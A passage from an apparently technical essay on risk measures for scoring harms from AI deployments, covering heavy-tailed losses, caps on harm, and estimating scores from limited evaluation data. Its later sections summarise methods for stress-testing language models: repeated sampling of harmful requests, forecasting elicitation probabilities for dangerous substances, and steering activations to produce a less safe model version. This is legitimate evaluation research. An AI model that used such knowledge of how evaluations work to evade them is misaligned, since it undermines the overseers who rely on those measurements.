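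Keeping ordinary law invariance leaves very little choice of measure. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that if a measure is monotone, time-consistent and law-invariant, has the constant-shift property, and gives every possible harm a positive score, it must be the entropic measure described earlier, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)]. The limiting cases are the mean as θ approaches 0 and the worst case as θ approaches infinity, and only these two members of the family are also distortion measures. Kupper and Schachermayer assumed an infinite sequence of dates, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough, so the result applies even when there is only a single review.

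The entropic measure's exponential form makes it time-consistent as long as θ stays the same. If R is the score at the review, exp(θR) is the expected value of exp(θX) given the review's findings. Averaging over all possible findings gives E[exp(θX)], the same value as without a review. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that if θ falls over time, the regulator may refuse something that is sure to pass the next review, but will never approve something that is sure to fail it. If θ rises, the reverse holds, so a regulator who expects to become stricter could approve a deployment now and be certain to withdraw it later.

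*Commonotonicity and time consistency for Lebesgue continuous monetary utility functions* (Delbaen, 2019) proves a theorem about risk measures that are coherent, comonotonically additive and time-consistent, satisfy a continuity condition, and give every possible harm a positive score. The measure need not be law-invariant. If enough uncertainty remains after the review, the measure must score any harm settled by the review at its expected value, although the probabilities in that expectation can differ from the evaluator's own.

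An example with h(s) = √s shows the source of the conflict. The review will reveal one of two equally likely situations. In situation 1, deployment A causes a harm of 2 and deployment B causes none. In situation 2, both cause a harm of 2 with probability 0.25, and otherwise neither causes any. B causes harm only when A does, so the two harms are comonotonic.

| | Review score in situation 1 | Review score in situation 2 | Today's score, stage by stage |
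|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At the review, the scores of A and B add up to the total's score in both situations. Today their scores are 1.71 and 0.71, which add up to 2.41, while the total scores 2. The total will score 2 at the review either way, so it carries no risk before then, but A and B each do. Today's scores would add only if the weights on the two situations summed to 1, as probabilities do, but the square root gives each situation a weight of 0.71. Delbaen shows how to construct such a pair of comonotonic harms for any two quantities known at the review, so today's scores add for all comonotonic harms only if every weight on what the review reveals behaves like a probability.

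The measure can still distort the probabilities of what happens after the review, as an example from Delbaen shows. But an evaluator who used it would have to count a catastrophe that the review will settle, such as the discovery of a fatal flaw, at its expected value. In continuous time, comonotonic additivity and time consistency together make the whole measure an expectation, so it can't distort the later probabilities either.

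Neither theorem is a reason to avoid distortion measures for a single decision about a year's harm. A regulator who plans several reviews could keep ES or another distortion measure for the full year and accept sometimes refusing a deployment that would later have passed. That seems a smaller problem than ignoring the tail by using the mean, or looking only at the worst case.

### Benefits that do not offset harm

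A regulator may also want to ignore benefits. Santos and colleagues explain the argument from finance, which is that capital rules exist to protect a bank's creditors, who do not share in its profits. Similarly, the people a deployment harms may not be the ones it helps. But a score that ignores net benefits cannot be comonotonically additive.

Deployment X from the earlier tables has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss and scores 10.2 with h(s) = √s. Suppose it also brings a guaranteed benefit of $100 million. The net result is never harmful, so a score that ignores benefits must be 0. But a guaranteed amount is comonotonic with everything, so additivity requires the combined score to be 10.2 + 0 = 10.2, which is a contradiction. Santos and colleagues prove that the same contradiction arises for every monotone score except the one that is always zero.

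Santos and colleagues also consider a milder rule, which allows a negative score for a deployment that does enough good but doesn't let benefits affect any positive score. Most distortion measures fail this too. In the earlier example with outcomes of −1, 0 and 99, the square-root score was 9.2, but it would be 9.9 if the evaluator counted the −1 as 0. They show that quantiles, including the worst case, are the only distortion measures that satisfy the milder rule, and that the worst case is the only coherent one among them.

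The conflict disappears if the harm variable never falls below zero, because there is then no surplus to ignore and no guaranteed benefit to produce the contradiction. But the evaluator has to remove benefits before adding deployments together. If one deployment causes a harm of 10 in the same year as another prevents a harm of 10, removing the benefit first gives a total of 10, while adding first gives 0. Removing the benefit first is appropriate when the harm and the benefit fall on different people.

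Additivity can also fail when a developer holds its reserves in a risky asset. Suppose a developer must hold enough to cover its harm in at least 95% of years, and holds shares that lose half their value in 4% of years. A harm of 10 that occurs every year requires 10 in shares. A harm of 10 that occurs only in a different 4% of years requires nothing. Together they require 20, because any smaller reserve would fall short in 8% of years. With cash, the two together would require 10, the sum of the separate requirements. Santos and colleagues report that VaR, ES and every mixture of ES other than the mean lose comonotonic additivity when the reserve asset is risky. A developer's own shares would be a particularly poor reserve, since they would probably fall when its model caused harm.

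### Proportional scaling and the convex alternatives

Proportional scaling, called positive homogeneity earlier, follows from additivity and monotonicity. A harm X is comonotonic with itself, so ρ(2X) = ρ(X + X) = 2ρ(X), and repeating the step gives ρ(nX) = nρ(X) for any whole number n. Because X is the sum of m copies of X/m, ρ(X/m) = ρ(X)/m, and the two results together cover all positive fractions. For any other positive number a and a nonnegative harm X, aX lies between rX and sX whenever r and s are positive fractions with r < a < s. By monotonicity, ρ(aX) then lies between rρ(X) and sρ(X), and since r and s can be arbitrarily close to a, ρ(aX) = aρ(X).

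*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the standard objection to proportional scaling from finance, that a large position can be more than proportionally risky because it is hard to sell when markets dry up. Greater damage can likewise be more than proportionally risky if emergency services run out of capacity. Majumdar and Pavone defend proportional scaling as a change of units, since the figure for a deposit in cents should be 100 times the figure in dollars, but that defense doesn't cover doubling the actual damage.

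Convex risk measures drop proportional scaling and subadditivity but keep a weaker reward for diversification. The score of a mixture of two harms is at most the same mixture of their scores:

ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ wρ(X) + (1 − w)ρ(Y) for w between 0 and 1

Setting Y = 0, which scores zero, shows that doubling a harm at least doubles its score. The entropic measure with positive θ is the best-known example. The table, in millions of dollars, compares it with three distortion measures for a single loss with a 1% probability.

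| Size of the loss | Mean | Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | ES at 0.99 | Entropic, θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 18.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 908 |

The entropic measure is close to the mean for the $10 million loss and close to the worst case for the $1 billion loss. For very large losses, the score is roughly the loss minus ln(1/p)/θ, where p is the probability of the loss. Reducing p therefore hardly lowers the score, which is a serious defect in a score meant to encourage safeguards. A safeguard that cut the probability of the $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.1% would lower the entropic score by only 5%, compared with 68% for the square-root distortion.

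Other convex measures grow less steeply. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) lists a family defined by

ρ(X) = inf over t of { t + E[ℓ(X − t)] }

One can read t as money set aside in advance and ℓ as a penalty on any harm that exceeds it. A penalty of 1/(1 − τ) per dollar of excess gives ES at level τ, and an exponential penalty gives the entropic measure. If the penalty is x + x²/20 on an excess of x million dollars, and zero when there is no excess, the 1% chance of losing $100 million scores 6 and the 1% chance of losing $200 million scores 22. Doubling the loss therefore multiplies the score by 3.7, compared with 6 for the entropic measure. The regulator still has to choose ℓ, which is harder to explain than a weight on probabilities because its effect depends on the size of the loss.

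The entropic measure is additive for independent harms, because the expectation of exp(θX + θY) is then the product of the separate expectations. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that, for bounded harms, every score that respects first-order dominance and adds across independent harms is a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of θ. If the score must cover all harms with finite moments, only the mean meets both requirements, which is a severe restriction when tails are heavy. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) calls additivity over independent risks "a strong and highly restrictive assumption".

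The mean plus a multiple of the variance is also additive for independent risks, as *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) notes. But it can violate dominance, so it gives the worse robot controller the lower risk score in Majumdar and Pavone's example.

A regulator who must add separate scores can therefore choose a rule that is exact for independent harms or one that is exact for comonotonic harms. Adding entropic scores understates the total when deployments fail together, as in the earlier example of a $200 million risk split between two deployments. Adding scores from a concave distortion measure can overstate the total but never understates it. For deployments that share a model, overstating the total seems much safer than understating it.

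The entropic measure may be better suited to controlling an AI agent's actions one by one, where time consistency matters more. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a system that prices each action an agent wants to take, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, by comparing it with a safe default. The action goes ahead only if its price fits within the remaining reserve. Chen requires the pricing rule to be time-consistent and calls it convex, not coherent, because entropic measures do not scale proportionally. In a live test on a database, the system prevented losses from all three AI models when the reserve was small. The reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority varied 22-fold across four settings. Refunds and database changes vary in size only within a limited range, so one value of θ might work for all of them. Dangerous capabilities could cause anything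 from a minor theft to a catastrophe, and a θ that gives sensible scores at one end of that range would give almost the mean or almost the worst case at the other.

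## Harm without an upper bound

Almost every harm variable so far has had a maximum, usually $100 million. Wang and Ziegel's version of the theorem that singles out distortion measures covers only harms of this kind. If harm never exceeds M, then h(S(x)) is at most 1 below M and zero above it, so the score cannot exceed M. The theorem's proof also depends on a maximum, because it builds each harm from finitely many layers.

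Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to unbounded harm by defining the score only for harms whose integral is finite and adding a condition called continuity at infinity. This condition requires the score of the capped harm min(X, M) to approach the score of X as M grows. Bounded harms meet it automatically, since a high enough cap doesn't change them.

The new condition rules out scores with a term that depends only on the tail's limiting behavior. One example is VaR at 0.95 plus the limit of (1 − u) × q(u) as the level u approaches 1. The extra term is zero for every bounded harm, and it is additive for comonotonic harms because their quantiles add. If S(x) = 1/x for x above 1, this rule gives a score of 21, but capping the harm at any level above 20 lowers the score to 20. The rule meets the original four conditions wherever the limit exists, but no distortion function produces it.

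Whether the integral is finite depends on how steeply h rises near zero and how slowly S falls. For ES and the dual power transform, h has a finite slope at zero, so the integral is finite whenever the mean is. For h(s) = √s, Wang and colleagues' condition requires slightly more than a finite variance. For example, if S(x) = 1/(x ln x)² for large x, the variance is finite, but √S(x) = 1/(x ln x) has an infinite integral.

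### Which scores are finite

The standard model of very large losses is the Pareto distribution, S(x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, with harm never below 1. The tail index α sets how fast large harms become rare, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The score is

ρ(X) = 1 + ∫₁^∞ h(x^(−α)) dx

The integral of x^(−c) from 1 to infinity is 1/(c − 1) if c is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so the mean is finite only if α exceeds 1. The ES and dual power scores are finite exactly when the mean is, because for small s the distortion function of ES is a multiple of s and that of the dual power transform lies between s and ks. The Wang transform multiplies a small probability s by a factor that grows without limit as s falls, but more slowly than any power of 1/s, so its score is also finite whenever α exceeds 1. The proportional hazard transform turns x^(−α) into x^(−rα), so its score is finite only if rα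 exceeds 1. VaR is always finite because its h is zero for small s, so the integral ends at the quantile.

| Measure | Finite when | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | always | 4.6 | 21.5 | 316 |
| Mean | α > 1 | 1.5 | 3 | infinite |
| ES at 0.99 | α > 1 | 7.0 | 64.6 | infinite |
| Dual power, k = 10 | α > 1 | 2.9 | 12.6 | infinite |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | α > 1 | 2.6 | 18.9 | infinite |
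| Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | α > 2 | 3 | infinite | infinite |
| Worst case | never | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Every concave h gives an infinite score in the last column, because the score is never below the mean, which is infinite there. Convex risk measures without proportional scaling do no better. The entropic measure, for example, is infinite for a Pareto tail with any α, because exp(θx) grows faster than any power of x.

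Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point to range value at risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels and ignores everything above the upper one. It is a distortion measure and always finite, but it is not subadditive. The score also depends heavily on the upper level the evaluator chooses. For α = 0.8, the average between levels 0.95 and 0.999 is 286, and raising the upper level to 0.9999 increases it to 632.

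When scores are infinite, comonotonic additivity and subadditivity still hold formally, but both reduce to comparing infinity with infinity. One deployment gets the same score as a thousand copies of it, and a safeguard that cuts every harm by 90% does not change the score.

Chen and Wang suggest that such harms can still be compared by subtracting their quantiles level by level and integrating the difference, rather than integrating each harm's quantiles separately and comparing the results. Applied to ES, this method would correctly rank the deployment with the safeguard as better. But it produces only a ranking, so a regulator would have no number to compare with a limit.

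### When independence makes the total worse

As earlier examples showed, VaR can fail subadditivity at some levels even for light-tailed harms. When harms have an infinite mean, it can fail at every level. The Lévy distribution, with survival function S(x) = 2Φ(1/√x) − 1 and tail index 1/2, gives an exact case.

The Lévy distribution is stable, which means that the sum of independent copies has the same shape as one copy. The proof uses the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], which determines a distribution completely and multiplies when independent variables add. For positive t, the Lévy distribution has

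φ(t) = exp(−√t × (1 − i))

Squaring φ(t) doubles the exponent, and 2√t = √(4t), so φ(t)² = φ(4t), which is the characteristic function of 4X. The total harm from two independent deployments therefore has the same distribution as four times the harm from one. If the two harms were comonotonic, the total would be only 2X.

At level 0.95, the VaR of one deployment is 254. The total harm of two deployments has a VaR of 1,017 if they are independent and 509 if they always do the same harm. If X is the harm of one deployment, the total harm of n independent deployments is distributed as n²X. The average harm of 100 independent deployments is therefore distributed as 100X, whereas averaging normally makes outcomes more predictable.

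The reversal occurs because large totals arise differently in the two cases. If the harms are independent and heavy-tailed, their total exceeds a high level x mainly when one of them exceeds x alone, which has probability about 2S(x). If they are comonotonic, their total exceeds x when each is above x/2, which has probability S(x/2), or about 2^α × S(x). Independence is therefore worse when α is below 1, since 2 is then greater than 2^α.

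This argument holds only far into the tail. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved the result at every level for Pareto harms with α of at most 1. Any weighted average of independent, identically distributed such harms first-order stochastically dominates a single one. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) lists earlier special cases, including two Pareto harms with α = 1/2 and Ibragimov's 2005 result for stable distributions on the positive axis, which covers the Lévy example.

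To prove this for two equally weighted harms with α = 1, let d = 2x − 1. Each harm is at least 1, so if either one is at least d, their average is at least x. The chance that at least one reaches d is 1 − (1 − 1/d)² = (2d − 1)/d². This is at least 2/(d + 1) = 1/x, the chance that a single harm reaches x, so the average is at least as likely to reach x as a single harm is. For a smaller α, each harm is an increasing convex function of a harm with α = 1. The average of such a function's values is at least its value at the average, so the result still holds.

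Chen and colleagues also allow some negative dependence, and they cover the case where each harm occurs only if a trigger event does. The harms may share a trigger or have different ones. The version with triggers suits catastrophic misuse, since most years would have none.

They also prove that the result cannot hold when the mean is finite. The average and the single harm then have the same mean, and one distribution can dominate another with the same mean only if the two are identical. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) compares diversified portfolios with each other. Chen and Wang report its finding that spreading a fixed exposure more evenly over such losses makes the total worse.

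This would overturn the earlier advice to spread AI deployments over several models. If harm from each model had an infinite-mean Pareto distribution, the combined harm from ten independent models would be more likely to exceed any given total than the harm from one model whose deployments all did the same harm. Pooling risks would not protect insurers, for the same reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that, with heavy enough tails, each new policy increases exposure to catastrophe faster than it increases the premiums available to cover it.

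### Does a limit on harm solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that no real harm is infinite. An AI model cannot kill more people than there are, so every mean is finite and the original theorem applies. Suppose X is the number of deaths from a deployment, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of 1, and replace it with min(X, M). ES at 0.99 is then

ES = 316 + 100 × ∫ x^(−0.8) dx, with x running from 316 to M

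which is about 500 × M^0.2 − 1,265. The table compares three caps.

| Cap M | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 | Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 316 | 6,660 | 6,630 |
| 100 million | 316 | 18,640 | 105,000 |
| 8 billion | 316 | 46,550 | 1,460,000 |

Raising the cap on deaths from one million to eight billion multiplies ES by 7 and the square-root score by 220, although the three distributions are identical below one million deaths. With the highest cap, 89% of ES comes from outcomes above one million deaths, which have a probability of about 1 in 63,000. About a fifth of ES comes from the death of everyone, which has a probability of 1 in 84 million.

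The evaluator knows the maximum number of deaths, about eight billion. But using that cap assumes that the same power law holds from one death to eight billion, which no one can check with data. Financial harm has no equally clear maximum. Chen and Wang accept that money is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. They also warn that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results.

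A cap also leaves much of the diversification problem unsolved. Capping two harms at M doesn't change the chance that their total exceeds any level below M, because a harm large enough to be capped exceeds that level by itself. In the Lévy example, with a cap of eight billion, independence still doubles VaR at 0.95. The cap makes ES finite and subadditive again, but diversification barely lowers it. For two independent deployments with α = 0.8 and the same cap, ES at 0.99 is only about 0.5% below the sum of the separate scores, because the worst years nearly always contain one enormous harm and one ordinary one.

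Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, handle the cap on harm more smoothly. They stretch the scale of harm so that the cap moves to infinity while values far below it hardly change. They then fit an unbounded tail on the stretched scale and convert back to get a finite "shadow mean". *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to war deaths. When the minimum size for including a war is low, the shadow mean is almost three times the average of the recorded deaths, and in another case the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 7.5. The method avoids piling probability onto the cap, but the shadow mean still depends on where the cap is.

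### Capping the total or capping each harm

An evaluator scoring several deployments also has to decide whether to cap each deployment's harm or the total. Suppose two deployments cause identical harm in every year, each with α = 0.8. Capping each at eight billion gives two scores of 46,550, which add up to 93,100, while capping the total at eight billion gives 80,700. The harms are comonotonic but the results differ, so a rule that scores the capped total is not comonotonically additive.

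No adjustment of h can fix this, as a simpler case shows. Under such a rule, a guaranteed harm equal to the cap gets the same score as a guaranteed harm twice as large, but additivity requires the second score to be double the first. Santos and colleagues found the same problem in the opposite case, where scores ignore benefits.

Capping each harm separately keeps the scores additive but counts people twice. The two deployments could then have a combined harm of 16 billion deaths, because each capped figure is the number of people a deployment would kill if it acted alone.

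The evaluator could prevent double counting by dividing the cap among the deployments. With a thousand deployments, each would have a cap of eight million, and the ES for one would drop from 46,550 to about 10,750. But this score cannot distinguish a deployment that might kill eight million people from one that might kill everybody, and it changes whenever someone launches another deployment.

It seems better to cap harm at a level that data or detailed scenarios can support, score the capped harm, and set a separate limit on the probability of exceeding that level. With a cap of one million in the example, the regulator would see an ES of 6,660 and a 1 in 63,000 probability of exceeding the cap. That probability may be little more than a guess, but reporting it separately would keep the guess from being hidden in the score.

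### Evidence on the shape of the tail

Chen and Wang collect published tail indices for many kinds of loss. Estimates for nuclear accidents are between 0.6 and 0.7. Estimates for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two are significantly below 1.

Researchers disagree about whether the index for cyber losses is above or below 1. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analysed incidents from 2008 to 2020 and found typical estimates below 0.5 for most incident types and industries. Only 3,792 of more than 132,000 recorded incidents had the loss and company data they needed, so the sample may not be representative. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports an index significantly above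 1 but below 2. In that range, ES would be finite and the square-root score infinite.

The harms most relevant to a shared AI model are those that affect many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to identify more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year. A power law was a plausible fit to these sizes, with a density exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to α = 0.74.

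At that index, an event ten times as large is 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold band of sizes therefore adds about 1.8 times as much expected harm as the band below it, so the total grows without limit. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation across their resampled estimates is 621 years. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better, though not significantly. Victim counts are also an imperfect guide to losses. The CrowdStrike outage was the costliest event of the period but ranked third by victims.

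Pandemic deaths are the nearest historical evidence for biological misuse. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They estimated a tail parameter (1/α) of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That puts α at about 0.62, which implies an infinite mean, though a finite mean is well within the range of uncertainty. Capping deaths at the world population, they got a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above a threshold of 200,000, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. In their formula, doubling the cap would raise the shadow mean by about 30%.

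*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution fits equally well. Samples simulated from it were indistinguishable from the real record. The record is also patchy and lists only the Black Death between 735 and 1485. Accounting for the upper limit set by world population changes even the largest observation by less than 1%, so we cannot tell from the data whether the tail bends before it reaches that limit.

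A finite mean would not make the score much safer to use. Corral's log-normal has a mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, but 90% of that mean comes from epidemics larger than any on record, and more than half comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. An evaluator who adopted this distribution would still need to cap the number of deaths, and the choice of cap would still largely determine the score.

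None of these records includes catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The cyber claims end in 2024, before any model could break into a hardened network unaided. AI could change both the number of very large attacks and the speed of the response. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails, because small changes in an AI system can abruptly push it into a different pattern of behaviour. This mechanism does not supply a tail index.

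*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that a standard insurance model of AI risk requires someone to specify a distribution of losses given that an incident occurs, even in the model's simplest version. That version uses an exponential distribution, which makes every measure in the first table finite except the worst case. An evaluator who chose it for convenience would be assuming, before seeing any test results, that losses have no heavy tail.

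## Estimating the score from limited evaluation data

The simplest way to estimate a distortion score is to treat the available results as if they were the whole distribution. Suppose an evaluator has n results, such as the total harm in each of n simulated years, and sorts them from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ. The share of results above x takes the place of S(x), and the integral becomes a weighted sum:

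estimate = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = h((n − i + 1)/n) − h((n − i)/n)

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator. With 1,000 results and ES at 0.99, the ten largest results each have weight 0.1 and the others have none. With h(s) = √s, the largest result has weight 0.032 and the smallest 0.0005.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a rare loss. Deployment X from the earlier tables has a square-root score of 10.2. If an evaluator takes 100 independent draws, there is a 37% chance that the $100 million loss never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.3. There is also a 37% chance that it appears once, giving about 10.2, and an 18% chance that it appears twice, giving about 14.3. The average estimate is 8.0. For any concave h, the average estimate is at or below the true score, because random variation in the observed shares lowers the average value of h.

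### When no test fails

If the harm never appears in the sample, the plug-in estimate is zero, but the true score may be large. Suppose a harm of size M has an unknown probability p in each of 1,000 independent trials and never occurs. The chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% at p = 0.003. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 0.003, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. When p is below 0.01, ES at 0.99 is 100pM, so the score could still be about 0.3M.

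| Measure | Upper limit after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of 0.01M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.003M | 300 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 300 |
| Dual power, k = 10 | 0.030M | 3,000 |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 0.040M | 6,800 |
| Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | 0.055M | 30,000 |
| ES at 0.95 | 0.060M | 6,000 |
| ES at 0.99 | 0.30M | 30,000 |

VaR needs few trials only because it ignores any harm with a probability below 1%. Measures that give more weight to rare catastrophes need more trials to show that those catastrophes are rare. Lowering the limit by another factor of ten, to 0.001M, takes 300,000 clean trials for ES at 0.99 and three million for the square root.

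The table treats each trial as one draw of the year's harm, but a test trial is usually a single attempt. At a failure rate of 0.003 per attempt, a deployment that receives a million attempts would have about 3,000 failures. Estimates are even less certain for expensive tests, which are run fewer times. Claude Mythos Preview made ten attempts at The Last Ones, for example, and if ten runs were all clean, the upper limit on p would still be 26%.

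### A guarantee for toxicity scores

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the plug-in estimator to control the toxicity of a language model's responses. The method uses two ratings of each response: a human rating, which defines the harm but is expensive, and a cheap machine rating, which may be wrong. The developer wants a cutoff on the machine rating that keeps a chosen distortion score of the human ratings below a target.

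The developer samples several responses to each of n prompts and has people rate them. For each possible cutoff, the developer keeps the responses with machine ratings below it and records the worst human rating among them. This gives one number per prompt, and the plug-in estimator turns the n numbers into a score. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit. Raising the cutoff can only admit more responses, so it never lowers the true score. The developer raises the cutoff until the upper limit reaches the target. In use, the system samples responses until one has a machine rating below the cutoff, or declines to answer.

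The method guarantees that the true score stays below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model or the quality of the machine rating. A poor machine rating makes the system discard more acceptable responses, which uses more computing time but does not invalidate the guarantee.

The method requires the prompts to be independent draws from the same population as the prompts in use, and the ratings to be bounded and have a continuous distribution. The weights on the quantiles must also be bounded, so h cannot be infinitely steep. ES and the dual power transform meet this condition, but the square root and the Wang transform do not. Chen and colleagues treat VaR separately. They promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but the theorem for their main method holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows.

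The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and the Berk–Jones bound both hold for finite samples. DKW limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one at any point. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this limit is 1.75 percentage points. The DKW bound on the score therefore assigns the highest possible rating to the top 1.75% of outcomes, which is more than a sixth of the tail that ES at 0.90 averages. For ES at 0.99, it assigns the highest rating to the whole tail, and more than 18,000 prompts would be needed to give any useful limit. The Berk–Jones bound is tighter near the ends of the distribution.

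In the experiment, Chen and colleagues sampled 40 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts from a public toxicity dataset. They used Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data to produce the machine ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was between 0.57 and 0.78. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to test it, for ES at levels 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

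All three bounds kept ES below its target on the test prompts. The main method came closest to the target and so discarded the fewest responses, and its advantage grew at higher levels. The DKW bound was the most cautious, and Berk–Jones fell in between. But Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment only 15 times, and only three times for Berk–Jones, which is too few to check a 95% guarantee closely.

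Each finite-sample bound covers every quantile at once, so it remains valid for every h, an advantage this comparison leaves out. The main method's margin applies to one h chosen in advance. The finite-sample bounds would therefore suit a developer who publishes ES at all levels.

These methods are hard to apply to catastrophic harm. If 1,000 trials all show no harm, the main method's estimate and margin are both zero, so its upper limit is also zero. For ES at 0.99, the DKW bound gives an upper limit of M, the largest possible harm, while the exact calculation for pass/fail results gives 0.3M. The main theorem requires a continuous distribution, so it does not cover harm that is usually zero, but tests for rare and severe harm usually produce this kind of data.

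### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures is more informative if the evaluator measures how close each query came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these to forecast behaviour over far more queries.

They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

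ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives ψ = −(b + ln n)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. This score converts back to an elicitation probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that it shrinks to two-thirds of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the riskiest query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million, all far above the probability of any query in the test.

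To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The tail-fit forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The tail fit underestimated the true value 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the tail fit tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

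With samples of 1,000, the average errors in estimating aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad output) were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. How much an error changes the risk score depends on the distortion function h. If the estimate of a small probability is 20 times too low, the mean and expected shortfall (ES) are also 20 times too low, but the square-root score is only 4.5 times too low.

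Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which a developer can calculate without sampling. This probability understates the danger because a model can express the same harmful answer in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, this test used 10,000 queries per setting, required a lot of sampling, and left out substances for which the model already failed often.

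The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment that receives billions means extending the same line a thousand times further, with the same risk of error as extending a power law for deaths beyond the largest recorded disaster.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation needed to measure small elicitation probabilities. They first show that sampling one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with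 random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The method is importance sampling, which draws outputs from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for the difference. If the original model produces output x with probability p(x) and the less safe version produces it with probability q(x), each harmful output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over all samples, with harmless outputs counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate.

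Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 samples and the less safe version gives half the time. Each appearance in the less safe version's samples counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 of those samples, the answer appears about 250 times, and the estimate is close to 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer has a 95% chance of never appearing.

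Real models have many possible harmful answers, and the two versions may favour different ones. If the less safe version seldom gives an answer that the original model gives more often, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two versions similar. They make the model less safe by adding to its internal activations a vector calculated from the difference between its average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They can then mix the less safe version's next-token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

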